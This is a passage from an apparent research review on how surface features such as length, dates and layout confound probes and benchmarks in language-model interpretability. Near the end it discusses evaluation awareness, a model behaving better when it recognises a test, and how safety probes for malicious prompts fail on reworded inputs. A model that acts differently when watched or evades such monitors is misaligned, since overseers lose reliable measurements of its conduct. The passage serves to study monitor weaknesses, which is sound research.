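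Removing features one at a time can wrongly suggest that opening negations don't matter. The AUC barely changed (0.714) without the opening-negation feature, and it fell to 0.641 without the negation count. Removing both lowered the AUC by more than the two separate drops combined, because the two features carry some of the same information.

They also tested the TruthfulQA classifier on two new sets of 131 answer pairs. In the first, a language model had written the false answers in the style of true ones, with negations, hedges and extra length, and the true answers as short, plain statements. The classifier chose the false answer every time. In the second, which was written without regard to style, it chose the true answer 59.5% of the time. The cues therefore carry over to new text to some extent, but the classifier does not detect truth itself.

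A classifier limited to six word counts and ratios captures less than a language model, but its score is easier to attribute to surface features. Namjoo and colleagues cite a study by Chandak and colleagues in which a fine-tuned language model reached 83% on the binary TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. The model may have used surface cues that the six features miss, or it may have used factual knowledge to identify the true statements.

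### The same audit on other datasets

Namjoo and colleagues applied the same six features to 13 other datasets with two labels. The table shows ten of the 14 datasets, including TruthfulQA.

| Dataset | Text the classifier sees | Accuracy | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | correct and hallucinated answers | 0.944 | 0.973 (0.970 to 0.975) |
| MedHallu | correct and hallucinated medical answers | 0.742 | 0.821 (0.816 to 0.826) |
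| TruthfulQA | true and false answers | 0.689 | 0.715 (0.688 to 0.738) |
| MultiNLI | hypotheses | 0.622 | 0.641 (0.628 to 0.655) |
| SNLI | hypotheses | 0.558 | 0.591 (0.578 to 0.605) |
| FEVER | factual claims | 0.548 | 0.578 (0.568 to 0.587) |
| OpenBookQA | answer options | 0.750 | 0.542 (0.529 to 0.554) |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions | 0.618 | 0.525 (0.505 to 0.546) |
| PIQA | solutions to everyday physical problems | 0.502 | 0.509 (0.501 to 0.515) |
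| RTE | hypotheses | 0.487 | 0.500 (0.435 to 0.571) |

HaluEval QA tests whether a system can recognize hallucinations, false statements that a language model has made up. Its hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and its correct ones 2.3, so length alone nearly determines the label. Removing the three features related to length and word variety lowers the classifier's AUC from 0.973 to 0.544. Another benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA with their labels, and the classifier scores 0.971 on those items. A "hallucination probe" trained on either dataset could easily learn to detect length instead of hallucination.

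MedHallu better illustrates a difference spread over several features. Word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710, and all six features together give 0.821. Equalizing only the lengths would probably have left much of the leakage in place.

The classifier's accuracy of 0.750 on OpenBookQA is high only because three-quarters of the answer options are wrong. Its AUC of 0.542 is close to the chance level of 0.5, which shows that the surface features contribute little.

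### Years and other numeric tokens

Benchmarks for membership inference show how much a few numeric tokens can reveal. A membership-inference attack uses a model's behavior to decide whether a text was in its training data. Testing one requires texts that the model has seen and comparable texts that it hasn't. Many developers don't publish their training data, so researchers often treat older texts from a likely source as "seen" and texts from after the model's training cutoff as "unseen". The two classes then differ in age as well as membership.

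Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, tested these datasets with a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. They used a random forest that combined 500 decision trees, each at most two questions deep, and gave it every word that occurred in at least 5% of the training texts. They trained it on 80% of each dataset, scored it on the other 20%, and averaged five runs. The classifier did not use the language model that the attacks were meant to test.

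*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) uses a similar classifier and two simpler rules. The first rule predicts "unseen" if a text contains a date that is too late. The second looks for short phrases that are common in seen texts and rare in unseen ones. On each of eight datasets, at least one of these methods outperformed the best published attack. The table gives the AUCs from both studies next to those of the best attack that Das and colleagues found for each dataset.

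| Dataset | Surface-only AUC | Study | Best reported attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events) | 0.99 | Meeus and colleagues | 0.839 |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | 0.937 | Meeus and colleagues | 0.880 |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | 0.914 | Das and colleagues | 0.880 |
| Project Gutenberg (whole books) | at least 0.97 | Meeus and colleagues | 0.856 |
| Temporal Wiki | 0.799 | Das and colleagues | 0.796 |
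| Temporal arXiv | 0.753 | Das and colleagues | 0.745 |
| arXiv papers before and after a cutoff | 0.690 | Meeus and colleagues | 0.678 |
| arXiv papers before and after a cutoff | 0.723 | Das and colleagues | 0.678 |

In WikiMIA, the most useful words were years, including "2014", "2022" and "2023". The passages describe events, so they nearly always contain a date. The date rule, with 2023 as the limit, identified 52.3% of the seen passages while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. At the same false positive rate, the best attack that used a model identified 43.2%, and the bag-of-words classifier identified 94.7%. In the arXiv papers, the years were in the citations. Das and colleagues classified a paper as seen if it cited nothing from 2022 or later, and identified 10.6% of the seen papers with no false positives.

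A classifier can still detect the difference in age after the years are removed. In a dataset of arXiv abstracts, which rarely contain dates, the classifier of Meeus and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.596 using words such as "training" and "github" that had become more common. For Project Gutenberg, an archive of old books, the dataset's makers had matched the two classes on original publication year, between 1850 and 1910. But the archive had added the unseen books later and had changed its standard introductory text in the meantime. When Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last 10% of each book, the AUC was still 0.889, partly because the books added later contained fewer old spellings such as "mediæval".

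A classifier can also exploit the identity of a source. In BookMIA, excerpts by the same author can occur in both the training and test data. When Das and colleagues kept all of each author's excerpts on one side of the split, their classifier's AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803. Grouping by author has the same purpose as keeping both TruthfulQA answers in one fold.

To check that the method doesn't find differences everywhere, Meeus and colleagues also ran it on the Pile, a public training dataset with a randomly selected test set. Across seven kinds of text, the AUC was between 0.481 and 0.551. They also tried published attacks on a lightly deduplicated version of this random split, and none did significantly better than chance.

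An attack's score of 0.839 on WikiMIA can't count as evidence that it detects real traces of training when a classifier with no access to the model scores 0.99. The attack might still be detecting such traces, and these results don't prove that the attacks work by detecting dates.

Later benchmarks had mixed results. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) trained simple classifiers on features of the texts alone and evaluated them with five-fold cross-validation. On WikiMIA-24, an updated version of WikiMIA, the classifiers' AUC was 0.999, practically equal to the best attack's 0.998. On the text part of VL-MIA, a benchmark for models that process both images and text, it was 0.849 for 32-token passages and 0.955 for 64-token passages. WikiMIA-hard did much better, with a classifier AUC of only 0.577, compared with 0.640 for the best attack. That lead is more interesting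 because surface features explain less of the attack's score, although a stronger surface-only classifier might narrow it.

### What a score near chance proves

A surface-only score near 0.5 means that this kind of classifier, with these features and this part of the input, could learn little about the label. A classifier with other features may learn much more. In SNLI, the six features give an AUC of 0.591, which suggests mild leakage, yet a classifier that sees every word in the hypothesis picks the correct label out of three for two-thirds of the items. The six features don't record individual words such as "sleeping" or "outdoors". Namjoo and colleagues interpret the 0.528 score of their own pruned version of TruthfulQA with the same caution. In their view, it puts a limit on the answer-only leakage that the six features can express but doesn't show that the dataset is clean.

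As with single features, the interval is a better guide to balance than the significance test. The classifier scores exactly 0.500 on RTE, but RTE has only 277 texts and the interval extends to 0.571. Its score of 0.509 on PIQA is significantly above chance (p = 0.021), but the interval ends at 0.515.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, identified a gap that remains even with unlimited data. A classifier that sees part of the input can't detect a cue that exists only in the combination of the parts. To demonstrate this, they added a meaningless code word to each SNLI premise and another to each hypothesis, and let the combination determine the label:

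| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone predicts the label. If the dataset consists only of these nine combinations, premise-only and hypothesis-only classifiers both score at chance, but a model that sees both words can label every example correctly without understanding anything.

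Feng and colleagues then looked for such cues in the real SNLI. With BERT, a hypothesis-only classifier reached 70.10% accuracy. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so the classifier now solved 15% of the items it had missed. In one item, it labeled the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" a contradiction once it also saw the word "camera", because children near cameras in the training data were usually smiling. Feng and colleagues consider the noun useless to a human reader, which is debatable, since a camera does make a smile somewhat more likely. But a classifier that relies on the noun hasn't compared the two sentences.

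SNLI also has a simpler cue of this kind, which a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect because it does not see the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

Most probing datasets have one text per item, and a surface-only classifier can use all of it, but it can still miss differences that appear only in combinations of features. Suppose half the prompts in each class contain a digit and half contain a question mark, but the reasoning prompts always have both or neither, while the others have exactly one. Both features have an SMD of zero, and a logistic regression on these two features scores 0.5. A decision tree that checks for a digit and then for a question mark could classify every prompt correctly. Researchers who want to rule out such combinations have to include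 them as features or use a classifier that can learn them, and they need enough texts to keep the classifier from fitting noise.

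## Can a small imbalance explain an interpretability finding?

A small imbalance in one surface feature can't produce a high probe score by itself, and we can calculate how much it could contribute with simple arithmetic. But many small imbalances can add up, and even one can change which property a probe responds to.

### The most that one cue can contribute

Suppose two classes are the same size, and a yes/no cue appears in a share p₁ of one class and a smaller share p₂ of the other. The best rule that uses only the cue assigns every text with the cue to the first class and every text without it to the second. Its accuracy is

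½p₁ + ½(1 − p₂) = 0.5 + D/2, where D = p₁ − p₂.

In the trimmed collection, 18% of the 500 reasoning prompts and 12% of the 500 others contain a digit, so a rule that labels a prompt as reasoning only when it contains a digit is right 53% of the time. A probe that scores 90% on these prompts must be using something besides the presence of a digit. But if a probe scores only 56%, digits could account for half of its margin over chance.

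Similar arithmetic applies to individual model components such as SAE features, which researchers often rank by Cohen's d, the SMD of their activations. A feature that is 1 when the cue is present and 0 otherwise has a d equal to the cue's SMD. Random variation in its activation would only lower d, so a feature that responds only to the presence of the cue cannot have a d larger than the cue's SMD.

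| Cue rate in the two classes | Best cue-only accuracy (and AUC) | Highest d of a pure cue detector |
|---|---|---|
| 18% and 12% | 53% (0.53) | 0.17 |
| 6% and 0% | 53% (0.53) | 0.36 |
| 30% and 10% | 60% (0.60) | 0.52 |
| 60% and 10% | 75% (0.75) | 1.23 |
| 90% and 10% | 90% (0.90) | 2.67 |

A digit detector would therefore fall far short of a d of 1 on the trimmed prompts, but a detector for a word found in 60% of one class and 10% of the other could easily reach it.

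These limits apply only to the feature as measured. In the earlier example, where reasoning prompts contain six numbers and trivia questions contain one, D is zero for "contains a digit", but the count of numbers always identifies the class. For a feature with several values, D becomes half the sum of the absolute differences between the classes' shares at each value. In this example the sum is 2, so D is 1 and the accuracy is 100%.

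### How weak cues add up

If k surface features are independent and normally distributed within each class, with equal spread and an SMD of s each, their sum has an AUC of Φ(s√(k/2)). The earlier example used this formula with s = 0.09. The best cut-off is halfway between the class means and gives an accuracy of Φ(s√k/2). The table uses s = 0.1, the conventional limit for a balanced feature. Its last column replaces independence with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of features within each class.

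| Number of features | Accuracy, independent | AUC, independent | Accuracy, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.53 | 52% |
| 25 | 60% | 0.64 | 55% |
| 100 | 69% | 0.76 | 56% |
| 400 | 84% | 0.92 | 56% |

It would take about 660 independent features, each with an SMD at the limit, to reach 90% accuracy. If every pair of features has correlation ρ, the SMD of the sum of k features is s√(k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)), where s is the SMD of each feature. This never exceeds s/√ρ. At ρ = 0.1, accuracy levels off at about 56% because each new feature mostly repeats information from the others.

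Correlation between features can also make their combination more informative. In the earlier balance table, length in words had an SMD of 0.03 and length in tokens had an SMD of 0.22. If their correlation within each class is 0.95, the best weighted combination has an SMD of about 0.61 and an accuracy of 62%, compared with 54% for length in tokens alone. The combination is roughly the number of tokens beyond what the number of words would predict, so it is high for prompts with rare words or long numbers. The table does not show this larger difference because it lists each feature separately.

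The formulas assume the classifier has the best weights, but in practice it must learn them from a limited number of texts. They are most useful for judging a published balance table. A researcher who has the texts can instead train a surface-only classifier and compare its score with the probe's. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) does this for questions at different levels of difficulty in Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of thinking skills. The probes reached about 90%, and the text-based baselines scored substantially lower. This comparison is better evidence than the paper's finding that question length did not differ significantly between levels (p = 0.053).

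### How differences survive balancing

Matching on coarse bins can leave a difference within each bin. Suppose a researcher matches prompts on length in bins of ten words, so that both classes have 100 prompts of 20 to 29 words. If 70 of the reasoning prompts but only 30 of the others have 25 words or more, D is 40 points within that bin, and length alone gives 70% accuracy there. Narrower bins reduce the problem but are more often empty. One control in *Learning to Read Out* replaces the tokens of a category with random tokens from the same bins of frequency, length and type, and relaxes the match when a bin is empty. The match is therefore loosest for unusual tokens, which have the fewest counterparts.

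Unmeasured features can also remain unbalanced, and matching on one feature can unbalance another. If the researcher balances digits by discarding reasoning prompts that contain them, many of the remaining reasoning prompts may be logic puzzles about Ann, Ben and Carl, which would make first names a cue.

Finally, two features can each be balanced while their combination is not, as with the digits and question marks earlier. In this less extreme invented case, half the prompts in each class are long and half contain a digit:

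| | Reasoning prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Long, with a digit | 200 | 50 |
| Long, no digit | 50 | 200 |
| Short, with a digit | 50 | 200 |
| Short, no digit | 200 | 50 |

Both features have an SMD of zero, but a classifier that picks the larger class in each row is right 80% of the time. This could happen if digits in long prompts are mostly quantities in word problems and digits in short prompts are mostly years. A linear probe could use this pattern if the model represents quantities and years differently.

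### Which of two correlated features does a probe learn?

A limit on accuracy doesn't show which property a probe responds to. To study this, researchers wrote passages that varied in 37 yes/no features, such as language, hedging and lying, and trained classifiers on pairs of features that always occurred together. For example, one class contained only code with Spanish text, and the other only English prose. They then tested each classifier on the two combinations missing from its training data, here Spanish prose and English code, to see which feature it followed.

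They ran this contest for 663 pairs of features on the small language model Qwen3-1.7B and gave each feature a "feature strength", so that the difference between two strengths predicts how decisively one feature wins. When they left a pair out and predicted its winner from the other contests, they were right for 96.5% of the pairs with probes and 92.4% with fine-tuned models. Language and all-capitals text were among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy, which safety researchers often want to detect, were among the weakest.

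For probes, a feature's strength depended mostly on how far it moved the model's average activations. Let a be the change in average activations from English to Spanish, and b the change from prose to code. If the training classes are English prose and Spanish code, they differ by a + b, and the simplest probe scores a text by its projection on that direction. Its scores for Spanish prose and English code differ by (a + b)·(a − b) = |a|² − |b|², so it follows whichever feature moves the activations further, regardless of which one the researcher meant to label.

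The evidence is preliminary. An AI system ran many of the experiments, and the researchers did not review the code in detail. They estimate about an 80% chance that the overall account is correct, but think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. The features also coincided perfectly in training, unlike in a residual confound, where the overlap is only partial.

The same algebra also covers a partial overlap. Let u and v again be the model's directions for reasoning and for digits, now at right angles. With D = 0.06, the difference between the class means is u + 0.06v. If v is five times as long as u, reasoning raises a prompt's score by |u|² and a digit raises it by 0.06 × 25|u|², or 1.5|u|². Digits then affect the score more than reasoning does.

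With the cut-off halfway between the class means and no noise, this probe classifies 940 of the 1,000 prompts correctly. It labels all 60 non-reasoning prompts that contain a digit as "reasoning" and makes no other errors. A small imbalance therefore can't explain the 94% accuracy, but it does make the probe unreliable on non-reasoning prompts that contain digits. A probe that adjusts its weights to reduce errors, such as logistic regression, would largely avoid the problem here, but a direction calculated from class means, which researchers often use to steer a model, would still have it.

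### Selecting the top few of thousands

Studies of SAE features or neurons add a selection step. Suppose an SAE has 20,000 features, most of which are unrelated to the class. With 500 texts per class, the measured d of an unrelated feature has a standard error of √(2/500), or about 0.063. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, about 70 unrelated features will exceed 0.17 by chance, and the highest will be near 0.25. A digit detector with a d of 0.17 would be hard to notice among them.

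With 5,000 texts per class and the same digit rates, the standard error falls to 0.02 and the highest chance value to about 0.08, so the digit detector now stands out clearly. Collecting more data removes features that rank high by chance but leaves those that detect surface cues. Whether the digit detector reaches the top of the ranking depends on the concept being studied. It ranks far below a single feature that represents reasoning with a d of 1, but if the model spreads reasoning over many features with a d of 0.1 each, the digit detector outranks them all. A small imbalance therefore matters most when the true effect is weak or spread over many features.

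Statistical corrections for testing many components have the same limitation. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls for such corrections when researchers screen thousands of neurons, and *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) offers one for SAE features. The method compares each feature with an artificial copy that has no link of its own to the label, and keeps the features that clearly outperform their copies. In the paper's example, it selects 129 features, of which at most 10% should be false positives. But a digit detector is not a false positive in this sense, because digits do help predict the label in that dataset.

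*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing each finding against explicit alternative explanations. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found "social" brain activity in a dead salmon. The paper points out that probes and SAEs can likewise yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. For a supposed reasoning feature, the alternative to test is that it responds to a cue word.

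To test that alternative, Ma and colleagues ranked an SAE's features by d, kept the top 100, and inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, these insertions alone activated 45% to 90% of the selected features. Ranking the features by AUC or by how often they were active gave consistent results, as expected, since those statistics also measure the difference between the classes. Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why SAEs may favor cues.

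### Holding the cue fixed

Researchers can estimate how much a known confound contributes without collecting new data. One way is to group the texts by the value of the cue and look at the results in each group. In the example above, this shows two things that the overall accuracy of 94% does not. The probe classifies all 850 prompts without a digit correctly, so it clearly uses something other than digits. It also labels all 150 prompts with a digit "reasoning", so digits influence it too.

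Pooling can reverse the direction of a difference. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how often two defensible analyses of the same model behavior lead to different claims about the circuit responsible. Pooled over all circuit sizes, the claims differed for 73% of pairs of analyses, compared with 68% for randomly drawn circuits, so the real circuits looked less stable than random ones. With circuit size held fixed, the figures were 27% and 42%, so the real circuits looked more stable. The pooled result came from the largest random circuits, which touched every component of the model and so could produce only one claim. Text length could distort a comparison of prompts in the same way.

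Researchers can also repeat the analysis on a matched subset or adjust for the cue by regression. Li, Wu and Cui (2026) did both in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*. They trained probes on sentence embeddings, vectors that represent whole sentences, to predict how many propositions people find in a sentence. Longer sentences usually contain more propositions, so a probe might only be measuring length. On 539 test sentences, token count alone had a rank correlation of 0.810 with the human counts, higher than the correlations for two of the three probes.

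For the adjustment, Li and colleagues regressed both the predictions and the human counts on token count, then correlated the residuals. For the matched comparison, they took 2,341 pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens but different human counts, and checked how often a predictor ranked each pair correctly.

| Predictor | Raw correlation | After adjusting for length | Correct on equal-length pairs |
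|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.810 | −0.042 | can't be scored |
| Probe, MiniLM | 0.827 | 0.490 | 69.8% |
| Probe, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.768 | 0.399 | 66.9% |
| Probe, Qwen3 4B | 0.789 | 0.455 | 71.0% |
| CPIDR (counts ideas by grammatical rules) | 0.659 | −0.179 | 41.6% |

In the raw correlations, CPIDR looks like a reasonable counter and the probes have no clear advantage over token count. With length held fixed, the probes' correlation falls by roughly half and CPIDR does worse than chance. Length therefore explains much, but not all, of the probes' original result. Both checks control only for token count, so another surface feature, such as the number of commas, could still contribute.

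Researchers can also make this adjustment at the level of whole datasets. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests whether a probe trained on one kind of grammatical error recognizes others. Across 40 datasets, similarity in length and vocabulary helped predict how well a probe transferred from one dataset to another, so the paper also reports accuracies after removing the contribution of similarity.

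Regression uses all of the data, but it depends on having the right model. If length affects the score nonlinearly and the model is linear, some of the confound remains. If the classes barely overlap in length, the adjustment relies on extrapolation. Regression can also remove part of the real effect. A sentence with more propositions usually needs more words, so some of what Li and colleagues subtracted was probably information about the number of propositions.

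If a single yes/no cue raises a score by c, the adjustment is c × D, which is the cue's contribution to the gap between the class means. In the digit example, this is 1.5 × 0.06 = 0.09, out of a total gap of 1.09 (in units of |u|²). Digits account for about 8% of the average difference between the classes, even though they have the largest effect on any prompt that contains one.

### When a correctness probe follows the model's own judgment

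Something similar seems to happen with probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Yi-Long Lu considers whether the model endorses its own answer, a confound that isn't a surface feature. Models usually endorse their correct answers more often than their wrong ones, so a "correctness direction" might track endorsement instead.

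Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a role in a film. For each question, Lu kept one correct and one wrong answer, asked the model whether it believed each one, and discarded pairs in which either judgment was uncertain. Lu took the activations from the last token of the answer, before asking the model to judge it. The important comparison is between correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A direction that tracks correctness should score the correct answers higher, and one that tracks self-judgment should score the wrong ones higher.

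Lu calculated a direction from one subject as the average activation for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones, without using the self-judgments, and tested it on the other subject. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the endorsed wrong answers tended to score higher on this direction than the rejected correct ones, with AUCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

The highest AUC came from a dataset with a fairly modest imbalance. According to the published counts, the model OLMo-3-7B endorsed 71% of the correct mathematics answers and 61% of the wrong ones. This is an SMD of about 0.22, and a classifier using only the endorsements would be right 55% of the time. Yet the direction from these answers, tested on the film questions, ranked an endorsed wrong answer above a rejected correct one 87% of the time. The algebra predicts this result if endorsement moves the activations much more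 than correctness does, although both could also be related to a third property, such as the answer's familiarity.

Lu then estimated separate directions for self-judgment and correctness, giving equal weight to the four combinations of correct or wrong and endorsed or rejected. On the conflicting cases in the other subject, the self-judgment direction predicted self-judgment with AUCs from 0.572 to 0.928, while the correctness direction predicted correctness with AUCs from 0.167 to 0.441, worse than chance. The contrast is the difference between these two AUCs and measures how much better the self-judgment direction transfers.

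Length could have produced this result, because the two kinds of conflicting answer sometimes differed greatly in token count. Lu therefore repeated the test on subsets matched for token count, and separately adjusted the scores for token count and for the probability the model assigned to its own answer. The table shows results for the four models using directions derived from the film questions and tested on mathematics, where the length imbalances were largest.

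| Model | Length SMD before and after matching | Answers kept | Original contrast | Matched contrast | Adjusted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.009 and −0.037 | 17.8% | 0.302 | 0.293 | 0.339 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.222 and 0.000 | 36.8% | 0.138 | 0.415 | 0.280 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.403 and 0.005 | 31.9% | 0.566 | 0.628 | 0.619 |
| OLMo-3-7B | −1.079 and −0.075 | 47.4% | 0.334 | 0.198 | 0.180 |

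Matching kept between 17.8% and 81.1% of the answers across the eight tests and brought every length SMD within 0.075 of zero. The contrast stayed positive in every test and was smallest for OLMo, at 0.198 (95% interval 0.065 to 0.329). Length may have accounted for a good part of OLMo's original contrast. Llama's contrast tripled after matching, so the difference in length had probably obscured part of the effect.

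Lu also calculated the directions from differences between two answers to the same question, which cancels anything the answers share, such as the topic and wording of the question. All eight contrasts remained positive, ranging from 0.130 to 0.748. The results cover only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and on which it was confident in both judgments. The directions were also based on averages, so a more flexible probe might still find information about correctness that transfers.

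## Do probe results survive when surface features are controlled?

Some probe results collapse when researchers control surface features, while others weaken but survive. The outcome often depends on the probe's training data. When researchers retrained a probe on texts that separate a surface cue from the concept, the probe usually stopped relying on that cue, although another cue sometimes remained available.

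### Early controls

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from a model's activations. As a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the probe to predict it, which a probe can do only by memorizing words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, an early language model, a probe on the first layer predicted parts of speech slightly better than one on the second layer, but the second-layer probe was much more selective. Memorization may therefore explain the first layer's small advantage.

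High selectivity makes memorization an unlikely explanation, but a surface confound can produce high selectivity too. In the unbalanced collection of reasoning prompts, digits predict the real labels but not random ones. A probe that detects only digits would therefore do well on the real labels and poorly on random labels, so it would count as highly selective without detecting reasoning.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) tested whether a model needs the information that a probe finds. They trained models for natural language inference on control datasets in which a property such as verb tense had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from the models' activations, so a probe's success doesn't establish that the model uses the property for its task. The experiment doesn't show what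 the probe responds to. If past-tense sentences in the probing data often contain "yesterday", a tense probe could still be detecting that word.

A third approach is to remove biased items from the test data. In edge-probing tests, a classifier predicts a grammatical property of a word or phrase from its representation. Critics distrusted these tests because classifiers often scored about as well on a network with random weights as on a trained language model. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023), Ray Choudhury and Kalra found several biases in common test sets, including items that a classifier could answer from memory of the training data. After they removed the biased items, trained models clearly outperformed random ones. This strengthened the case that the trained models encode grammar, although such cleaning covers only known biases.

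### Does the probe detect a test or the layout of a test?

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Safety researchers study it because a model that recognizes tests could behave better in them than elsewhere. Several studies trained probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts and took the probes' success as evidence of evaluation awareness. But benchmark questions usually have a fixed layout, such as a question followed by four options, and user prompts rarely do.

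Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed the context of a prompt with its format:

| | Evaluation | Deployment (ordinary use) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT prompts, rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free form | first turns of dialogues from the benchmark MuTual | first prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations |

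Length was an obvious confound, since the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the original ShareGPT prompts had a median of 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of ShareGPT prompts for each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts per class. This matched the two groups that earlier studies usually compare. The other two groups remained unmatched, as the rewritten prompts were slightly longer and the MuTual turns were shorter. Devbunova matched length in characters, not tokens.

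Devbunova then trained two kinds of logistic regression probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT prompts, so format and context coincided in its training data. Devbunova trained the paired probe on 80% of the prompts from all four groups and tested it on the rest. The table gives the share of each group that the probes at layer 24 labeled "evaluation".

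| Group | Correct label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual turns | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT prompts | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT prompts in benchmark format | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's answers follow format almost perfectly. With each group weighted equally, its accuracy is about 51%, compared with 98% for the paired probe. The result was nearly the same at the other layers. When Devbunova had the ShareGPT prompts rewritten in a formal academic tone but without the benchmark layout, the standard probe labeled almost none of them "evaluation", so it was responding to the layout, and formal language alone had little effect.

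The rewriting introduced a new confound because DeepSeek-V3, the language model that rewrote the prompts, sometimes filled in an answer. With these answers included, the standard probe labeled only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites "evaluation". After Devbunova removed them, it labeled 94–95% that way, so the accidentally added answers had been hiding part of the effect.

This is strong evidence against the standard probe but weaker evidence for the paired one. Both deployment groups come from ShareGPT, and neither evaluation group does. A probe that detects the topics of ShareGPT conversations, whatever their layout, could do as well as the paired probe. Holding out 20% of the prompts doesn't test for this, since the held-out prompts come from the same sources.

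Devbunova's results on safety benchmarks make this explanation more plausible. The two probes labeled all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench "deployment", although researchers wrote these harmful requests for testing. A bare request may contain nothing that marks it as a test. But the first turn of an everyday dialogue may not either, and the paired probe labeled every MuTual turn "evaluation". This pattern fits better with a probe that has learned to recognize particular sources than with one that detects evaluation in general. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to test the paired probe on new sources of both evaluation and deployment prompts. They would also need to test other models, since Devbunova used only one.

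The "deployment" label on the rewritten prompts is also debatable. It records where a prompt came from, but the model sees only the text, and a user's question followed by four options looks like an exam question to people too. The 94.5% result shows that the standard probe relies on layout, but the probe isn't clearly wrong to classify these prompts as "evaluation".

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) used the same four groups to test what models say when asked to classify prompts. In 32 runs on 5,733 prompts, the best AUC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 on ordinary transcripts to 0.491, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508. A classifier that judged only by format would score 0.5 if both contexts contained the same share of benchmark-format prompts. These two models scored above 0.9 on the real benchmark questions and near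 zero on the rewritten ShareGPT prompts, so they too seem to have judged by format.

Nayan and colleagues report that probes kept an AUC above 0.98 under rewrites that pushed the models' explicit classifications below chance. The activations evidently still separated the classes, but as with the paired probe, the separation could come from context or from any other difference that the rewrites preserved.

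### Malicious prompts and harmless copies

Probes for malicious prompts are a more practical case, because developers could use them to block harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They trained a support vector machine, another simple classifier, on last-token activations to distinguish prompts in a set of harmful requests from prompts in a separate set of ordinary instructions or questions. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of held-out prompts from the same sources. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases scored 84% to 100%, usually above 95%.

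That score alone doesn't show that the probes relied on vocabulary, so Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each malicious prompt with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "bomb" became "bread" in a request for instructions. The cleaned prompts should be labeled benign, but across three models, four malicious datasets and two benign ones, the probes gave that label to only 8% to 37% of them and labeled the rest malicious. Accuracy fell by 63 to 91 percentage points.

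To find out what caused the alarms, they had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts. The table shows the accuracy of probes whose benign training data came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

| Model | Malicious dataset | Original (malicious) | Cleaned (benign) | Cleaned and paraphrased (benign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
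| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned trigger words and the typical phrasing of the malicious instructions. The probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of prompts in the harmless part of XSTest, which contains questions such as how to kill a Python process.

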